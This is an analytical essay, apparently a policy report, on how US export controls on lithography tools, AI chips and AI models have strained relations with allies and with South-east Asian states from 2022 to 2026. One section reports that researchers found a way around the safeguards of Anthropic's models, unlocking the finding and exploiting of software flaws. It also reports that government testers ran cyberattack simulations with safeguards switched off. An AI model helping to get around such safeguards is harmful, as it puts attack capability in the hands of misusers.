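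The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, raised his objections with the US commerce secretary and members of Congress in June (van Gerven (2026), *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). On the same trip the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, according to Digital Pakistan. In November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the US chip curbs bill went "way too far" and that if Congress passed it, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it" (Stan (2026), *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He was due back in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen (2026), *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

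A Dutch minister had resisted a common European policy on export controls in 2023, but by 2026 the Dutch were seeking one. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake, because Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that the Commission was also considering countermeasures.

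Šefčovič also said that Europe's controls work and that nothing leaks. This does not answer the bill's sponsors, who object to sales and repairs that European law allows.

Japan has as much reason to worry, since the bill would affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. CSIS writes that Japan, like the Netherlands, still prefers multilateral controls to national ones that hurt its leading companies. The bill would also require Japan to review export licenses with at least a presumption of denial, an approach Japan reportedly decided against in 2023.

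### Would the deadline work as a threat?

In the earlier model, an ally gained security only by joining. Under the MATCH Act it would gain much of that security anyway, because an American rule would keep the same machines out of China. In the starting case, an ally that refuses earns 16 and one that joins gains 4 in security. If the ally refuses and Washington does nothing, it keeps the 16. If Washington carries out its threat and blocks all the sales, the ally loses the 16 but still gains 4, the same as if it had joined. On these figures the ally never does worse by waiting, however likely it thinks enforcement is.

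That result could change if Washington added penalties, or if the ally valued control over its own licences enough to act before Washington did. CSIS notes that allies might fear tariffs or the loss of American weapons and intelligence. The wish for control probably helped in 2024, when the Dutch listed ASML's older immersion machines, because Washington then left each licensing decision to them. The MATCH Act would require allies to refuse nearly all applications, and in the committee's version Washington would reimpose its controls on an ally that weakened them through its licensing practice, so matching US controls would give The Hague very little discretion.

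Enforcement is uncertain too. Under the text, officials "shall" impose the controls, which leaves them less discretion than the Battle Act did. But the same officials decide whether an ally's rules have the same practical effect, so an administration that preferred a truce with Beijing could certify weak controls as equivalent. Sjoerdsma's appeal to the administration is aimed at this discretion, and the suspended affiliates rule gives him some reason for hope.

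Washington would also find it hard to use its strongest penalty. ChinaTalk notes that it could in theory cut ASML off from American technology. But ASML is the only source of EUV machines, so this would also hurt the chipmakers Washington most wants to help, much as the 1982 penalties hurt American owners and suppliers of European firms. Restricting American parts for machines bound for China would be more believable.

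A deadline that passes without action would still do harm. Chinese buyers know from the countdown how long they have to order, and both versions of the bill acknowledge the risk of stockpiling during an extension. Buyers have known about the plan since April. China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen, which does not suggest a rush so far, although sales elsewhere may simply have grown faster. Washington would also find the next deadline harder to use, because allies would have seen this one lapse.

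### The controls that already exist

The Dutch and Japanese controls depend on governments that can grant more licences without changing any law. According to CSIS, both countries have worked discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public American mandate would make that harder and let Beijing treat each refused licence as obedience to Washington.

The committee's text of the bill also suggests removing exemptions like the one the Netherlands and Japan received in December 2024, as one way to pressure allies that do not match the new rules. Governments that adopted controls in return for an exemption would learn that Washington can later demand more to let them keep it. Tan warns that allies who bear the burden of American decisions without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating, and he points out that Washington has itself allowed sales to China of an AI chip made with EUV machines.

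So far the Dutch have threatened nothing of the kind. They have tightened their controls several times since 2023, and the EU list limits how far they could loosen them. Slower damage is more likely. Officials may grant licences a little more readily, and the Dutch and Japanese may take longer to list new tools because they expect Washington to claim jurisdiction over them anyway.

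## AI chips and AI models, 2022–2026

The United States needed Dutch and Japanese help to keep lithography machines out of China, but it could restrict AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, almost by itself. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them with American tools and software. The October 2022 rule required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its best chips to China. Through the foreign direct product rule, it also required factories in Taiwan to get a licence to make comparable chips for Chinese buyers.

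Other governments had little to agree to, because no Dutch, Japanese or South Korean company sold a rival to Nvidia's chips. In the earlier model, both π and b were therefore close to zero for their governments. Washington still depended on them in the longer run. Park (2026) points out in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that allied countries produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment that advanced AI computing requires. China could use both to build its own AI chips.

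Washington also updated the rule without waiting for other governments. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just under the 2022 limits, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened those limits in October 2023. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits.

### Made in Taiwan, sold in Singapore, rented in Malaysia

The rule was harder to enforce than to write because AI chips are easy to smuggle. An immersion lithography machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, but an AI chip fits in a suitcase and works wherever there is power and cooling. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about its size.

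Some chips get past the controls at the factory. In late 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside an AI processor from Huawei, which was on the American blacklist. The following January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data-centre chip unless a trusted company had designed it or they could rebut the presumption in one of a few set ways. In June 2025 Taiwan's government added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list of buyers that need a permit. Taiwan has also promised Washington that it will adopt the foreign direct product rule, which would go further than the list.

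Other chips are hard to trace after the first sale. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). To find out where a chip ended up, American officials therefore need company records from Singapore and customs records from the next country.

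Chinese companies could also rent the chips abroad. They had reportedly leased computing power from data centres in South-east Asia, where the same chips could legally operate (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, so a partner can still rent almost half its capacity to Chinese firms.

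Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips, but not to import them. The rule helps limit resale abroad but doesn't restrict renting, because rented chips stay in the country.

### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). The company allegedly funnelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

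At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $7.5 billion would buy 250,000 chips, more than CNAS's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because Megaspeed's purchases may span several years, and some of the chips may have stayed in South-east Asia while Chinese firms rented them.

The case was split among four governments. In 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks without their processors. The racks suggest that the chips were never installed at that site, but they don't show where the chips went. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that Megaspeed's local arm was not under investigation, because no foreign authority had made a formal request or supplied credible evidence. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was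 checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

Singapore investigated several companies in 2025, including Megaspeed. According to Teoh, Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. *Jensen Huang Has No One to Blame But Himself* (Shultz, 2026) cites a New York Times story reporting that the Commerce Department halted its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

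On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms to its main list of restricted buyers. The United States had asked other countries to police the trade, but according to Faisal it had added no company to its own list since October 2025, when Washington and Beijing agreed their trade truce.

### Three tiers that Washington never enforced

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide through a single system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners had almost unrestricted access to chips. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. The rule split the European Union, placing Germany and the Netherlands in the top tier and Poland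 and Portugal in the second.

The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The trade-law summary *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and firms that accepted certain safety and security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

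That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until 19 November 2026. For eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts restated older guidance.

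American policy toward countries such as Malaysia changed three times in 22 months. Before January 2025, Malaysian buyers needed no American licence for AI chips. The Diffusion Rule then capped their purchases, the May 2025 announcement removed the cap, and the November 2026 rule required a licence. Officials never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so few buyers can have lost much under it. But the rule had promised better access to buyers who met its security conditions, and any firm that spent money early to meet them did not get that access.

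### The H20 and the H200

Washington also changed course on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and in July the administration said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review.

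The Federal Register sets out the new policy's conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that production for China takes no factory capacity away from American orders, and the buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The policy's limit on H200 exports to China, half the number American customers buy, is generous. If American customers bought a million, up to 500,000 could go to China, more than three times CNAS's middle estimate for all the AI chips smuggled there in 2024. Licensed sales could therefore matter more than smuggling, depending on how many licences officials grant and how many chips Chinese firms want to buy.

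The reversal affected other governments through the controls on chipmaking tools, since they had no chip sales to lose. The Dutch had blocked sales of EUV machines to China and restricted sales of others, partly to keep Chinese factories from making chips like the H200. An American company could now sell China the finished chip, made in Taiwan with the machines that ASML was not allowed to sell to China. In effect the United States, the initiator, was backfilling behind its own partner, much as it had done to Japan over Soviet pipelayers in 1981.

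The earlier model gives a rough estimate of the damage. If American chip sales halve the ally's security gain in the starting case, the minimum it will accept after a first move rises from 12 to 14, so a bargain that was only just acceptable before no longer is.

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese firms which depend on American chips will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it with less money to catch up. They may be right, but ASML makes the same argument for its chipmaking machines, and a government that accepts it for chips will find it hard to reject for the machines.

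So far, the partners who followed have not loosened their own rules in response to the chip sales. The European Commission added ASML's most accurate immersion machines to the common list two months after Washington agreed to license the H20. Park sees the harm as a loss of credibility, because reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over the H20 left others unsure whether the United States meant to restrict the technology at all. That doubt matters most when Washington asks for something new, as it does in the MATCH Act. European officials gave other reasons for opposing the bill, mainly sovereignty, so it is hard to say how much the chip sales contributed to their opposition.

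### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to finished AI models. In a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, it told the American company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered every country, including allies, and applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

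Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then use the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody.

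On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The order lasted 18 days. The department ended it entirely on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

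The letter's legal basis was weak. The department relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter applied to users everywhere. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One customer, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The department withdrew the order but did not give up the claim behind it, so foreign customers have to plan for the possibility of another letter.

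No other supplier had to match this control, because America's allies were customers with no comparable model to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They conclude that a state without its own leading developer must treat access as something Washington can revoke in days, whatever its alliances. They consider this dependence a security risk in itself, because defenders as well as attackers use these models to find software flaws.

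When American nuclear supply became unreliable in the 1970s, Brazil could turn to West Germany, but AI customers have fewer alternative suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a government would need four to twelve times as much money to train one two years from now as it would today. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power that developers use for such systems.

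They therefore recommend that governments combine cheaper measures: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on hardware at home, sharing resources with their neighbours, and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch off the copies. An 18-day interruption may not be enough to make governments pay for these measures.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are good enough to be worth keeping in reserve. In July 2026 British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards,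 so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. A customer that fears another shutdown may be better off with a weaker model that nobody can withdraw.

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this reserve is more exposed to politics than people assume. In October 2026 China drafted its own export controls on AI technology. If the final rules cover the release of model weights, Beijing could hold back future models, though it could not recall those foreigners have already downloaded.

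### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department took a more conventional route to restrict access to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, regulates shipments of chips rather than the computing service. Anyone who ships an advanced AI chip to any country needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

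According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre exceeds the limit when the computing power available to such companies is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 has about 16,000 units, so about 750 of them reach the limit. Operators cannot stay under it by spreading a customer across several sites that work as one, and the rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers.

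The rule also covers chips that exporters have already delivered. An operator that starts renting to Chinese firms on a large scale after buying its chips must get a licence. An operator that was already doing so before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will judge applications case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

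A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers chips sent there unusually likely to end up in China. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies with an American parent are exempt if exporters file reports on the shipments. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to clear an order from a designer in a country where exports need a licence. It repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

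Under the rule, Washington will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the American control system, or blacklisting of the people and firms involved. Unlike the MATCH Act, the rule sets no deadline for governments and does not require them to pass a particular law, so they have to guess how much enforcement will satisfy Washington.

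The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written its remote-access rule and directed the bureau to issue it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Stan (2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The timing also suggests haste. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal (*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Stanciuc (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him on the day Washington blacklisted Megaspeed (*US blacklists Megaspeed*).

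### What the five countries could refuse

These countries' governments learned the details at about the same time as everyone else. Two days after the bureau released the text, Malaysia was asking Washington what the licences would require and how the rule treated data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister nevertheless said operators should comply.

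AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The ministries were also asking Washington about "trusted access" for Singapore companies, which the new rule puts at a disadvantage to American competitors in Singapore. CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026) reported that within a week Singapore was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls. Thailand said it would look more closely at data centres, and Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects.

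Unlike Japan and Norway in the Toshiba case, none of the five had made an earlier promise that Washington could hold it to. Their cooperation depends on what they stand to lose. American firms were Malaysia's largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with 38 billion from China, according to Mustaffa. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in that period.

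Complying is also costly. Three days before the bureau released the rule, Teoh, citing bankers, reported that lenders had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres while they waited to see what Washington would do. A former manager of one project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity operators had signed up for across South-east Asia might never open.

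The new rule gives these governments less reason to help than the exemptions of 2022 and 2024 gave allies. Under those exemptions, the United States gave up its claim of jurisdiction over a country's firms if the country matched American controls on Russia or on chipmaking tools. The new exemption depends on where a company's parent is based, and Malaysia was still one of the five even though it had required export permits for American AI chips since July 2025. Singapore's talks about trusted access may lead to an arrangement closer to the earlier exemptions.

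Malaysia has cooperated with Washington against chip smuggling but resisted limits on foreign investment. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, seven firms in all, the Malaysian government had data-centre operators told not to host or serve them. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). That condition is not among the November rule's main provisions, and Anwar seems to have been describing wider trade talks. He said Malaysia would not agree to terms that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets.
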